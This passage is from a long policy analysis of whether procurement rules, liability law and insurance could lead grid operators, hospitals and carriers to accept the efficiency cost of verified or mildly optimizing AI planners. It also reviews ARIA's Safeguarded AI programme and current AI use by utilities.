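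The successful flight did not make such proofs standard in military contracts. Fisher recounts in *Formal Methods at Scale* that Congress responded by directing the Defense Department to study the HACMS methods. Breaking Defense (2025) reported her saying that defence companies had the tools they needed but were far behind in adopting them, and that DARPA was offering seed funding to companies that make such tools. DARPA (2025) claims that its tools can secure nearly all the Defense Department's systems. If that is even roughly right, wider use of these proofs now depends on buyers requiring them.

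### Cheaper proofs from AI

AI has made proofs much easier to produce since late 2025. Donaldson, who has worked on software verification and testing for over twenty years, found the models of that period much better at formal proof than earlier ones, and used one to complete a sizeable proof in a language that was new to him. A conventional program checks the proof, so the buyer doesn't have to trust the AI.

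*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends, directed a group of AI agents and submitted a verified chip design for manufacture within weeks. That person had spent decades around formal proof, so an ordinary supplier might take much longer. *PROMISE* (2026) reports that AI methods become much less effective in large projects, as proofs grow and depend more on each other.

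None of this gives buyers a reliable new price per line, but the seL4 estimates show how much work AI would have to save to eliminate the premium for verified software. A second kernel would take about 2 person-years to write and 6 to verify. If AI cut the verification work by two-thirds, the total would be 4 person-years, the same as the estimate for a conventional kernel. But AI also speeds up ordinary programming, so the premium will disappear only if the cost of proofs falls faster than the cost of code.

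The cost of the specification is harder to reduce. As Donaldson points out, a proof checker can't detect errors in the specification, so people still have to review and test it. He also notes that the proofs require expensive computing.

### Fuel costs outside the purchase budget

The verified system in the tender carries a one-time premium of $1.5 million. If it also optimizes mildly, and this raises the utility's $400 million annual fuel bill by 2%, the extra fuel costs $8 million a year. Over ten years that adds up to $80 million, more than 50 times the purchase premium.

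The money for fuel usually comes from a different budget, so the purchasing department might approve the system without considering the $80 million, and the operations department might later switch off mild optimization to save that money. The supplier's contract wouldn't prevent this, because the utility runs the software and can change q itself.

EU procurement rules allow buyers to compare costs over a product's whole life. If the utility adds only the extra fuel to the safer bid, it compares $91.5 million with $10 million, and the safer bid needs a safety weight of 75% to win. If it adds the entire fuel bill to both bids, it compares $4,091.5 million with $4,010 million, and a weight of 7% is enough. The utility pays the same amount in both cases, but the price formula uses ratios, so the same difference counts for less when the totals are larger. A utility that put a dollar value on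 the extra safety could avoid this problem by subtracting that value from the safer bid.

### Evidence from green procurement

Governments have paid more for environmentally friendly products for decades, though often less than 15% more. In a 2003 study for California's state agencies, Greg Kats and his colleagues estimated the average premium for 33 green buildings at just under 2%, and expected lower energy bills and other benefits to exceed it. Buyers can't count on a similar saving from mild optimization.

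Government purchases can also drive away other customers because, as the economist Donald Marron pointed out, extra government demand may raise a green product's price. Suppose the government makes a fifth of all purchases, and a 1% higher price raises supply by 1% and cuts private demand by 1%. If the government buys 100 more units, private customers buy about 44 fewer, so total sales rise by only about 56. Verified software largely avoids this problem because a supplier can copy it at almost no cost.

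The evidence is mixed on whether public purchasing changes wider markets. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel (2014) studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet green standards. Private developers in those cities also adopted the LEED green-building standard more often than developers in similar cities, and more local professionals trained in it. In Sweden, Sofia Lundberg and colleagues (2015) found that environmental criteria in tenders for cleaning services had at most a weak effect on firms' decisions to bid. A later Swedish study co-written by Lundberg linked municipal purchases of organic food to an increase in organic farmland.

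Bastian Krieger and Vera Zipperer (2022) found that firms that won German contracts with environmental criteria became more likely to introduce greener products, but not greener production processes. Verification is a product feature, and a supplier that has paid for it once can offer it to every customer. Mild optimization is more like a production process, which a firm can use for some customers and not others.

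Suppose a freight carrier earns a fifth of its revenue from a public buyer that requires mild optimization, which raises the cost of the work it covers by 2%. If the carrier uses mild optimization only for the public deliveries, the buyer can cover the loss by paying 1.94% more. If the carrier uses it for all deliveries and can't charge its private customers more, the public buyer has to pay 9.7% more. The carrier would probably use separate planning programs for public and private deliveries so that it could offer the public buyer the much lower price, and the requirement would then change little beyond the public deliveries.

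### Government rules for buying AI

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the AI purchasing rules for most US federal agencies. Under OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), contracts must let an agency test and monitor a system regularly, and any independent evaluation must use the agency's own data. The rules don't cover common commercial products with embedded AI, such as map navigation systems, so some route-planning software may be exempt.

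The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, has required a separate clause in new contracts for large language models since 19 October 2026. The clause lets the government assess a model for safety and suspend its use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The supplier must provide reasonable ways for people to oversee the model, intervene and trace its steps (MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*). A grid scheduler that doesn't use a language model falls outside the clause.

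Under Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, public buyers choose the "most advantageous tender", which need not be the cheapest. The government's *AI Playbook*, also from February 2025, adds non-binding guidance on AI. EU law lets buyers weigh quality against price if the criteria relate to the contract. In March 2025, an EU-backed group of procurement specialists published updated voluntary model clauses for AI contracts, with a full version for high-risk systems.

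| Buyer | Testing | Performance | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies under OMB's rules | Regular evaluation, on data hidden from the supplier where the test is independent | Encouraged to pay for results and to restore an old version if a new one does worse | For high-impact AI, testing before use, an impact assessment and human oversight |
| US buyers under GSA's clause | Government may run automated assessments | Reasonable efforts to prioritize accuracy | Human intervention; government may suspend use |
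| UK departments | Guidance to test before launch and monitor afterwards | Buyer sets its own criteria | Guidance to keep meaningful human control |
| EU buyers that use the full model clauses | Supplier tests before delivery | Contract sets the level of accuracy | Risk management, robustness and human oversight |

OMB's rules and the EU's model clauses don't limit how hard a system may optimize, and the published summaries of GSA's clause don't mention such a limit. No public buyer is known to have specified one, though many contracts are confidential.

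Payment for results could discourage mild optimization, just as fuel-cost incentives can at a regulated utility. OMB warns agencies to check that such incentives match what they want. A buyer could follow that advice by paying for compliance with a limit on optimization, but the buyer would have to write the limit.

### Disputes, expertise and politics

The first obstacle is the budget. A purchasing officer who pays 15% more has to justify the extra cost immediately, and a council that needs to save $8 million can cut spending on the extra fuel in any year without cancelling the software contract.

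Losing bidders can challenge the award too. In the tender with a 30% weight on safety, the verified system lost by about 0.13 points. One more safety point out of 100 would have added 0.3 and changed the winner, so the losing supplier would have good reason to dispute the assessors' judgment. In the United States, a prompt protest to the Government Accountability Office usually suspends the contract while the office takes up to 100 days to decide. In the EU, a buyer that specifies a particular proof method generally has to accept an equivalent one, and would need to judge what counts as equivalent.

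Few public buyers have staff who would notice that a correct proof rests on an incomplete specification. AI may not solve this shortage. Donaldson expects it to leave fewer people with deep expertise and many more who know enough to use the tools. A buyer could hire an independent reviewer, but small hospitals and utilities would probably have to share one.

A buyer may also become dependent on the only supplier that can update the proof. OMB requires contracts to include protections against this, such as rights to code and help moving data to another supplier. For verified software, the buyer would also need the specification, the proof and the tools that check it. Even then, a new supplier could need months to understand them.

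Suppliers can influence the rules before any tender begins. GSA's first draft of its AI clause, in March 2026, would have banned AI components from foreign-controlled companies. After industry criticism, GSA dropped the ban in June and limited the final clause to purchases in which a language model is a material feature (Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026)). Some of these revisions may have been sensible, but they show how much a requirement can change before it reaches a contract.

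Agencies can also lose a supplier suddenly because of a political dispute. In early 2026, the US government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company and the Defense Department disagreed over how the military could use its model (Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*). FedScoop's *'Hallelujah'* reports concerns that an administration could use GSA's vaguer terms to favour or exclude suppliers for political reasons.

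Purchasing rules can change quickly after an election. OMB's current memo replaced one the Biden administration had issued about six months earlier. A signed contract is harder to change than guidance, so a buyer that wanted mild optimization to survive a change of government would do better to put the limit, and the money for the extra fuel, into a multiyear contract.

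## Liability rules and insurance contracts

A purchasing contract protects only the people who sign it. If an optimized schedule blacks out a city, or a badly planned truck route ends in a crash, liability law determines how much of the damage the operator must pay for. The prospect of paying can make it worthwhile for the operator to accept an efficiency loss even if no customer or regulator asks for one. An insurer that covers the operator's liability has a similar interest in how the operator plans.

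### The Hand rule and a $500 million accident

Under strict liability, an operator pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The best-known American test of reasonable care comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeals case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that liability depended on whether

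B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. He added that P is higher in a storm or a crowded harbour. When a precaution lowers the risk without removing it, P becomes the reduction in probability.

Take a firm for which mild optimization costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 1% to 0.4%. The expected harm falls by

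(1% − 0.4%) × $500 million = $3 million a year.

This is more than $2 million, so the Hand rule requires the precaution. A firm that can pay for the whole accident will adopt it under either form of liability. Under strict liability, its expected payments fall from $5 million a year to $2 million. Under negligence, they fall to zero, because a firm that took due care doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen.

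A real court wouldn't have these probabilities. The claimant would have to identify a precaution the firm left out and show that it would more likely than not have prevented the accident. In the example, mild optimization prevents 60% of accidents, so the claimant narrowly succeeds. If it lowered the yearly chance of an accident only to 0.55%, it would still save $2.25 million, more than it costs, but it would prevent only 45% of accidents, so the claim would normally fail. Strict liability is easier for victims because they don't have to identify a missing precaution.

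### Firms that can't pay

If the firm has only $100 million in assets, it can't lose more than that, so under strict liability mild optimization saves it 0.6% × $100 million, or $0.6 million a year. It will refuse a precaution that would save the public $3 million. Such a firm is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full damages a court might award. The economist Steven Shavell analysed these firms in *The judgment proof problem* (1986).

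A negligence rule gives this firm a somewhat stronger incentive, because taking care removes its whole expected payment of $1 million. The firm would adopt mild optimization if its assets exceeded $200 million under negligence, or $333 million under strict liability.

Small freight companies are an obvious concern. US law requires most interstate trucking companies to carry only $750,000 of liability insurance, an amount unchanged since the 1980s, and a company that leases its trucks may have few other assets to pay claims. It also has little reason to buy more cover, because much of the premium would go toward damage it could never have paid for itself. In Shavell's example, that share is seven-tenths for someone who buys $100,000 of cover. For the firm with $100 million that buys $500 million of cover, it is four-fifths.

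A government can make the insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that this tends to make firms more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful if insurers can't. Compulsory insurance may also shut out firms with few assets whose work is worth the risk.

The table applies both findings to the example. It assumes that premiums equal expected claims and that courts treat mild optimization as due care. The rows with insurance assume strict liability.

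| Who pays for the accident | Yearly saving to the firm from mild optimization | Worth $2 million? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm, in full, under strict liability | $3 million | Yes |
| The firm, in full, under negligence | $5 million | Yes |
| The firm, up to $100 million, under strict liability | $0.6 million | No |
| The firm, up to $100 million, under negligence | $1 million | No |
| An insurer that charges less for mild optimization | $3 million | Yes |
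| An insurer that charges the same either way | $0 | No |

### What an insurer can check

According to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, insurers can influence their customers by charging safer ones less, making a safety standard a condition of cover, auditing or monitoring them, and refusing claims from those who broke the terms. They can also exclude a risk altogether. Trout works for an AI insurer, though he did the underlying research before joining.

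The discount in the example is $3 million, and a firm could claim it while secretly optimizing fully. Refusing to pay after an accident may not deter this. Cheating saves the firm $2 million a year, while its expected loss is 1% × $100 million, or $1 million, even if the insurer always detects the cheating after an accident. The firm still profits, and the victims lose most of their compensation. An insurer would therefore have to check before an accident, perhaps by sealing the list of schedules and rerunning the draw as an auditor would, and it has a financial incentive to do so.

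An insurer would also need evidence that mild optimization deserves a discount. With 100 customers whose software optimizes mildly and 100 whose software optimizes fully, it could expect about 4 accidents in the first group and 10 in the second over ten years. Even that difference could be due to chance, and the software would have changed long before the ten years were up.

Trout argues that crude pricing still helps. Cyber insurers have made money by pricing on company size, sector and scale of use, and higher premiums discourage firms from taking on too much risky activity. The argument is reasonable, but a premium based on size alone gives the firm in the last row of the table no reason to change how it plans.

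Trout's comparison with fire insurance is more promising. A homeowner who builds in brick also protects the neighbours, and an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from the lower risk to every house. An insurer that covered many shippers and carriers in one supply chain would likewise gain when one of them avoided a fragile plan. But an insurer can sometimes reduce its payments without reducing harm. He describes cyber insurers whose lawyers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because the findings might prove negligence.

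### Boilers and nuclear reactors

Boiler insurance is a favourable case for using insurers as inspectors. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began business in 1866, the year after a boiler explosion on the steamboat Sultana killed more than 1,100 people. Its engineers examined boilers, and it could refuse cover to owners who didn't make repairs. Explosions became much rarer over the following decades, but better steel and state laws also contributed, so it is unclear how much the insurer achieved. Still, the method was sound because there were thousands of similar boilers to learn from, an inspector could see corrosion or test a safety valve, and much of the damage fell on the insured owner's property.

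Nuclear insurers have far fewer accidents to learn from, and the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the industry pays. Operators must carry $500 million of private liability insurance for a large plant, and the operators of all US reactors share losses above that, up to a total of about $16 billion. Trout attributes part of a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents to the insurers' inspections, safety ratings and risk models. He doesn't separate their effect from that of the federal nuclear regulator or the inspection body the industry set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

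Trout also reports that by the 1970s insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government study estimated one per 20,000. For 100 reactors, the two estimates imply one incident every four years and one every 200 years. He considers the insurers' estimate roughly right. But Three Mile Island is the only major meltdown at a US commercial plant since then, so their estimate looks accurate only if less severe events count as serious.

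The accidents that mild optimization might prevent are more like nuclear accidents, because they are rare and insurers would pay only part of the damage. Clear liability might help. Trout points to the workers' compensation laws of the 1910s, which made employers pay for injuries regardless of fault. Insurers then sent in safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though working conditions and machinery also changed.

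### AI exclusions and the wording of policies

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their policies instead of inspecting it. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy forms for US insurers. In January 2026 it introduced three exclusions for generative AI, which Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes as optional. One removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a general liability policy. Another removes cover only for harms such as defamation, and the third applies to a company's products and completed work.

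The products form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI, defined as a machine-based learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". A conventional power-scheduling solver isn't trained on data, so it should fall outside this definition. A route planner trained on past deliveries might meet it, since a court could call a route a response. The form makes no exception for software that has a safety proof or limits its search, so a firm that accepted the efficiency loss would lose the same cover as one that didn't.

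Insurers' filings with state regulators show what they may do, but less clearly what they intend to do. A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) has seen more insurers ask to use the three forms, but doesn't expect to learn how widely they apply them until policies come up for renewal. *The coverage gap*, an article in the newsletter aicentral, reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. It also reports that another insurer, W. R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could include the use of almost any modern planning software.

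Cyber insurance has changed less. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, notes that few cyber policies exclude AI, so the victim of an attack by an AI agent may well be covered. The agent's operator is less well protected, because its professional liability policy will generally pay only if somebody alleges that it committed a wrongful act, and running a scheduler at its normal settings may not look like one.

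CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that exclusions would remove the lower premiums that reward safer practice. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in 2026 that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would recommend other insurers to its clients. Marsh makes its money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in the outcome.

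### Dedicated cover and missing data

A small market sells policies specifically for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had taken a visible position on 461 of the combinations, of which 53% were claims of cover, 28% were ambiguous and 20% were exclusions. These figures come mostly from public descriptions, which can describe broader cover than the contracts provide, so Leung and colleagues treat the 53% as an upper limit. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurance covers is "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes it, according to Hindustan Times.

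Some of the new policies involve an audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, offers up to $50 million of cover tied to its own audit standard, AIUC-1. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often test a system in simulation before setting terms. An audit could check how a planner searches, though an insurer that also sells the audit standard has a commercial interest in certifying customers.

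Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a different type of policy, which pays out if an AI model falls short of the performance its supplier guaranteed to customers. For planning software, this could discourage mild optimization, because a quantilizer's schedules would score worse than the best ones. The supplier could avoid the problem by guaranteeing a lower saving, but it might lose customers to a rival that guaranteed more.

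Munich Re's limit is also $50 million. If an insurer pays at most that much for the $500 million accident, mild optimization saves it 0.6% × $50 million, or $0.3 million a year. The insurer could not afford a discount large enough to persuade the firm to spend $2 million. Adding the firm's own $100 million raises the joint saving to only $0.9 million. Limits may rise, and GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

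Insurers would first need to know how likely AI accidents are and how many could happen together. Leung and colleagues call dependence on a few AI models the one truly new problem for insurability, because a fault in one model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. They found no public product that covers such a combined loss. Planning software has the same weakness if many carriers use one supplier. If their maps shared an error, full optimizers would all choose the same flawed shortcut, while quantilizers that sampled independently would often choose different routes. An insurer might value this variety even if it didn't reduce the average loss.

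Trout's preferred remedy is a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its customers own. Utilities already have mutual insurers, and a mutual of grid operators could require a search limit from all its members and share the results. But it would need to cover most of the damage, or it would have the same weak incentive as the insurer with a $50 million limit.

### Software as a product in the European Union

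The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is strictly liable if a defect in its product kills or injures someone or damages private property, and national law can no longer cap its total liability. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

This liability rule mainly concerns suppliers. A grid operator that buys a scheduler becomes liable as a manufacturer only if it substantially modifies the software, and changing q within the supplier's settings probably wouldn't count. Only individuals can claim, so after a blackout a household might claim for an injury, but a factory couldn't claim for lost production.

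A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The existence of a better product doesn't prove a defect, so a claimant couldn't win merely by showing that a quantilizer was available. But a court can order the supplier to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the supplier refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A supplier that can document how its planner searched could defend itself more easily.

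The manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence could cover many of the hidden dangers that mild optimization is meant to reduce. It wouldn't cover a failure like that of the six gas plants on one pipeline, because anyone could have seen the shared pipeline on a map, but it might cover a more unusual one.

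Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. They may keep or introduce some exceptions to that defence. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 that would remove the country's €85 million cap on liability for injuries. If a country is late, its old law largely continues to govern claims between private parties, because a directive doesn't bind companies directly.

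A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people sue operators as well as suppliers. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and presume, in some cases, that an operator's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against an operator for careless use of a planner therefore still depend mostly on each country's negligence law.

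### Blame for rejecting a better plan

Liability can also punish mild optimization. A hospital that picks its operating schedule at random from the best 10% will sometimes treat a patient a day later than the best schedule would have. If the patient dies, the family's lawyer can rerun the software and show the court the best schedule. Under the Hand rule, the burden of following that schedule appears to be zero, or negative if it was also cheaper, so even a tiny reduction in risk makes the hospital look negligent. Like a utility in a prudence review, the hospital could not name the dangers it was avoiding by choosing at random.

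Experiments with mock jurors suggest that this worry is realistic. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) described to participants a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had found the bleed, compared with 50% if the system had missed it too. The effect shrank when participants learned how often the system raised false alarms. A hospital could similarly show how often the software's predicted time savings had failed to appear. But jurors might judge the hospital more harshly than the radiologist, because the radiologist made a mistake and the hospital would have rejected the better schedule on purpose.

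Doctors who adopt the practice early would be particularly exposed to liability, because courts largely judge them by what other competent doctors do. Following custom protects defendants less in other industries. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), another tug case, Hand held owners liable for not having working radios, even though few tug owners supplied them. A court could find a whole industry careless for optimizing fully, or one carrier careless for sending a truck on a longer route where it crashed.

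A written policy adopted before the accident would help the operator show that it had accepted a worse plan for the sake of safety. It would also prove that the operator knew about the better plan.

### Tariff caps and public immunity

These incentives are weakest for the institutions that could most easily absorb the loss. US utilities sell power under regulator-approved tariffs, many of which excuse them from paying for power cuts unless they were grossly negligent. FERC has approved similar limits for several ISOs. The usual justification is that customers would pay the damages through their bills. An operator running standard software at its standard settings would hardly be grossly negligent, so avoiding the six-plant schedule would save it almost nothing in damages.

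A utility may escape liability for a blackout even if it was grossly negligent. A jury found that Consolidated Edison had been grossly negligent in New York's 1977 blackout. Yet in 1985 the state's highest court rejected a claim by a tenant who had fallen on dark stairs in a shared part of his building, because the utility's customer for that area was the landlord, not the tenant. In Texas, the state supreme court ruled in 2023 that ERCOT, the grid operator, has sovereign immunity, the government's protection from being sued without its consent. ERCOT could therefore adopt mild optimization with little risk of being sued over the worse schedule, but it also faces little risk of being sued over a blackout.

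Many US states cap the damages that victims can recover from public hospitals. England's NHS hospitals have no such cap and share the cost of negligence claims through a public risk pool. For maternity care, each hospital pays an extra 10% into the pool and gets it back if it completes ten safety actions. A search limit could become one of these actions, but it would need an outside check, because some hospitals wrongly certified their own compliance and had to return the money.

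A utility can respond strongly when its liability has no such limit. In California, courts can make utilities pay for property that their equipment burns, even without negligence. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, expecting more than $30 billion in wildfire claims. That October it cut power to more than two million people in dry, windy weather so that its lines couldn't start fires. The shutoffs reduced output far more than mild optimization would, but customers bore most of the loss. In 2023 the state's supreme court blocked a lawsuit by customers who argued that PG&E's poor maintenance had made the shutoffs necessary.

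## Field trials and current use of AI in grids, hospitals and logistics

There is no public record of a grid operator, utility, hospital or carrier running a quantilizer, even as a trial. The main attempt to find adopters for guaranteed-safe AI was a British government programme, which shifted its focus to cybersecurity before reaching everyday operations. Operators use plenty of other AI, mostly to forecast demand, inspect equipment and advise staff.

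### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder, backs the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, launched the programme to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks what other AI systems propose against a mathematical model and a safety specification.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals, offered £5.4 million to about ten teams for pilots lasting until March 2026. Software developers and operators could apply. A second phase would have split about £8 million among two to four teams. ARIA's stretch goal was for an operator to be using the system in its real work by 2028, in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Possible uses included power dispatch, delivery routing and healthcare triage.

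ARIA wanted to disprove the claim that guaranteed-safe AI has no economic value beyond that of ordinary AI, so it aimed to beat operators' existing methods on both performance and robustness. Operators can accept such an improvement more easily than an efficiency loss. Suppose a grid's current method costs $1.02 million a day, a verified system $1.00 million and an unrestricted optimizer $0.99 million. The operator saves $20,000 a day by adopting the verified system. It would save another $10,000 with the unrestricted optimizer, but it has no reason to object to missing that saving until the optimizer is on sale.

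The first-phase projects covered grid flexibility, energy decisions, pharmaceutical logistics and manufacturing. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 supply-chain professionals for the pharmaceutical project, SAILS, and built mathematical models of their processes. HASH then began working with industrial partners on tools to cut costs and deliver more drugs on time. The page lists no measured savings or delivery times. The pilots were unlikely to produce many such measurements, because ARIA had asked them for test problems, data and a credible route to deployment.

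### The move to cybersecurity

In late 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. It later cancelled the second-phase call for physical systems such as grids, but let the first-phase projects finish. Programme director Nora Ammann gives two reasons in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026. First, general-purpose AI had improved faster than ARIA expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for fine-tuning its own models into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Second, timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely.

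Such an agreement would have worked like a uniform worldwide mandate. ARIA had also thought that developers might not make the riskiest AI openly available, but it now considers this false. If anyone can use a powerful model without a gatekeeper, an organisation that insists on a gatekeeper may have to absorb the efficiency loss alone.

Neither reason involves grid operators or drug companies rejecting the system, so the change of plan is weak evidence about whether they would adopt it. However, the change cancelled the phase that could have tested whether they would.

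The programme's first applications are now in cybersecurity. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a call, open since September 2026, that offers each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million to build security software with machine-checked proofs. Other specialists then attack the software. In 2024 ARIA had discouraged proposals for verified software in its call for pilots, reasoning that the AI community already considered it possible and valuable. Ammann still lists energy dispatch and supply chains as later applications, but the programme ends in 2027.

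A safety specification in the new thesis might limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. A quantilizer limits it relative to a trusted base distribution, and its bound also covers outcomes that nobody has written into a specification.

Ammann also hopes to use "neural certificates" where an ordinary proof would be too hard to find. Suppose a controller must restore a grid's frequency to normal after a disturbance. A neural network could learn a formula V that is zero at the normal frequency and positive everywhere else. If a small, trusted program then shows that V falls by at least 10% at every step from any allowed starting point, the frequency must return to normal. The certificate would be valuable to an operator, but it would not measure how hard the controller searched for the cheapest way to do so.

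### What grid operators and utilities use AI for

FERC, the US power-market regulator, held its yearly conference on market software in July 2026. The agenda, *Supplemental Notice of Technical Conference on Increasing Market and Planning Efficiency* (2026), includes several AI projects that are close to operational use, but no talk on deliberately weaker search.

The grid operator MISO tested a neural network that combines demand forecasts from several suppliers. It learns when each supplier tends to be wrong and adjusts the forecasts' weights hour by hour. On a limited period of past data, it cut the average error by 14% and the error at peak hours by more than 40%. MISO was still assessing it under other weather conditions. A better forecast should lower costs without weakening the optimization, since the scheduling software still minimizes cost for whatever demand it is given.

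GE Vernova, which makes power equipment and software, used AI to speed up unit commitment, the scheduling of power plants. Most limits in a scheduling problem, such as the ratings of lines that are never close to full, don't affect the answer. GE Vernova trained a model on thousands of solved problems to predict which limits the solver could leave out. This cut solving time by up to 87%, enough to shorten a 20-minute run to under three minutes. If the model leaves out a limit that matters, the schedule could overload a line, so a grid operator would need to check the finished schedule against the full list. The operator could use the saved time to close the remaining gap to the optimum, which is the opposite of mild optimization.

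New York's ISO has presented a tool, still in development, that helps its staff decide whether to start more plants after the day-ahead market closes. The tool can also hold back stored energy for later hours of high demand, and it still looks for the cheapest schedule that keeps this safety margin. New England's ISO has proposed valuing gas plants' capacity by how much it adds to reliability compared with other capacity, because gas can run short in winter. This addresses a danger much like that of the six plants on one pipeline, but it depends on someone noticing the danger first.

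Other projects help planners and engineers outside the control room. Argonne National Laboratory demonstrated an AI agent that turns a planner's question into code, runs the simulation and checks the output. Southern California Edison worked with ThinkLabs on requests to connect new customers. Each request takes engineers about six hours of work, but the queue means it takes 30 to 35 days to complete. ThinkLabs says its system can recommend solutions and write the engineering report in under 90 seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ThinkLabs AI Teams with Southern California Edison to Explore AI-Powered Solutions* (2026). The article appeared as business content and relies on the company's figures.

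Asianet Newsable's *Data Centre Boom Puts Pressure on Power Grids, AI Offers Solutions*, which draws partly on a vendor's report, describes a New York utility that uses AI to inspect more than 45,000 miles of overhead lines. It also reports that California's ISO is experimenting with Genie, a generative AI system that looks for signs of trouble in real-time data. NREL, a US government laboratory, has built a control-room chatbot, eGridGPT, which it describes as supporting operators' decisions. A later presentation, NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), sets the goal of making the chatbot trustworthy enough to help operators.

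In the AI uses closest to grid operations, the AI's output still goes through a person or a conventional solver before it reaches the power plants. Electricity buyers bear most of the cost of a bad forecast or schedule, and they would also bear most of the cost of mild optimization.

### New York's reporting order

On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days. The commission wants to know which types of AI the utilities use and how, and will use the answers to decide what further rules it needs (WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026)). One official described a failure or misconfiguration of these systems as a new category of risk. The utilities describe their own systems, though Walton (2026) calls this an audit in *New York audits utility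 AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. The order doesn't tell utilities to limit how hard any program searches.

In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer advocate asked the state's utility regulator for a similar review. They want details of every AI system and how closely people oversee it, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). WSHU describes a review of the regulator's own use of AI, but Keller's *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (2026) makes clear that the petition concerns the utilities.

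*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) reports that uneven and unauditable results are already limiting the wider use of AI. One expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. A utility in that position also couldn't prove it had run a quantilizer honestly. The logs that regulators may eventually demand for ordinary AI would therefore make mild optimization easier to check.

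Some in the power industry might also object to a random draw on principle. An opinion column in RTO Insider urges the industry to define "reliable AI" before importing "stochastic behavior into systems designed for determinism". Publishing a quantilizer's random seed would answer part of that objection, but dispatchers would still find it harder to predict tomorrow's schedule.

### RAND's simulated grid

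Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, simulated a grid in which more and more operators adopt AI. The paper, from the US research organisation RAND, hasn't been formally peer reviewed.

Generators in the model choose how much power to produce, and firms that buy for groups of customers choose how much to consume. Every operator pays a penalty when supply and demand don't match. The measure of performance is total welfare, which is the benefit to the buying firms minus the cost of generation and the penalty. In each round, the model picks one operator at random and lets it change its decision unless a communication fault has cut it off. The operator chooses action a with probability

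Pr(a) = exp(T·u(a)) / sum of exp(T·u(b)) over all available actions b,

where u is its payoff and T measures how strongly it favours the best action. Operators with AI can choose any feasible action, while the others can choose only actions close to their current one.

The longer list of options can be dangerous. Suppose T is 1 and an operator without AI has two options, with payoffs of 10 and 9. It picks the better one 73% of the time and loses only 1 point of payoff when it picks the other. An operator with AI has the same two options plus 1,000 terrible ones with a payoff of 0. It is very unlikely to pick any particular terrible option, but its chance of picking one of them is 3.2%, or about once in every 31 turns.

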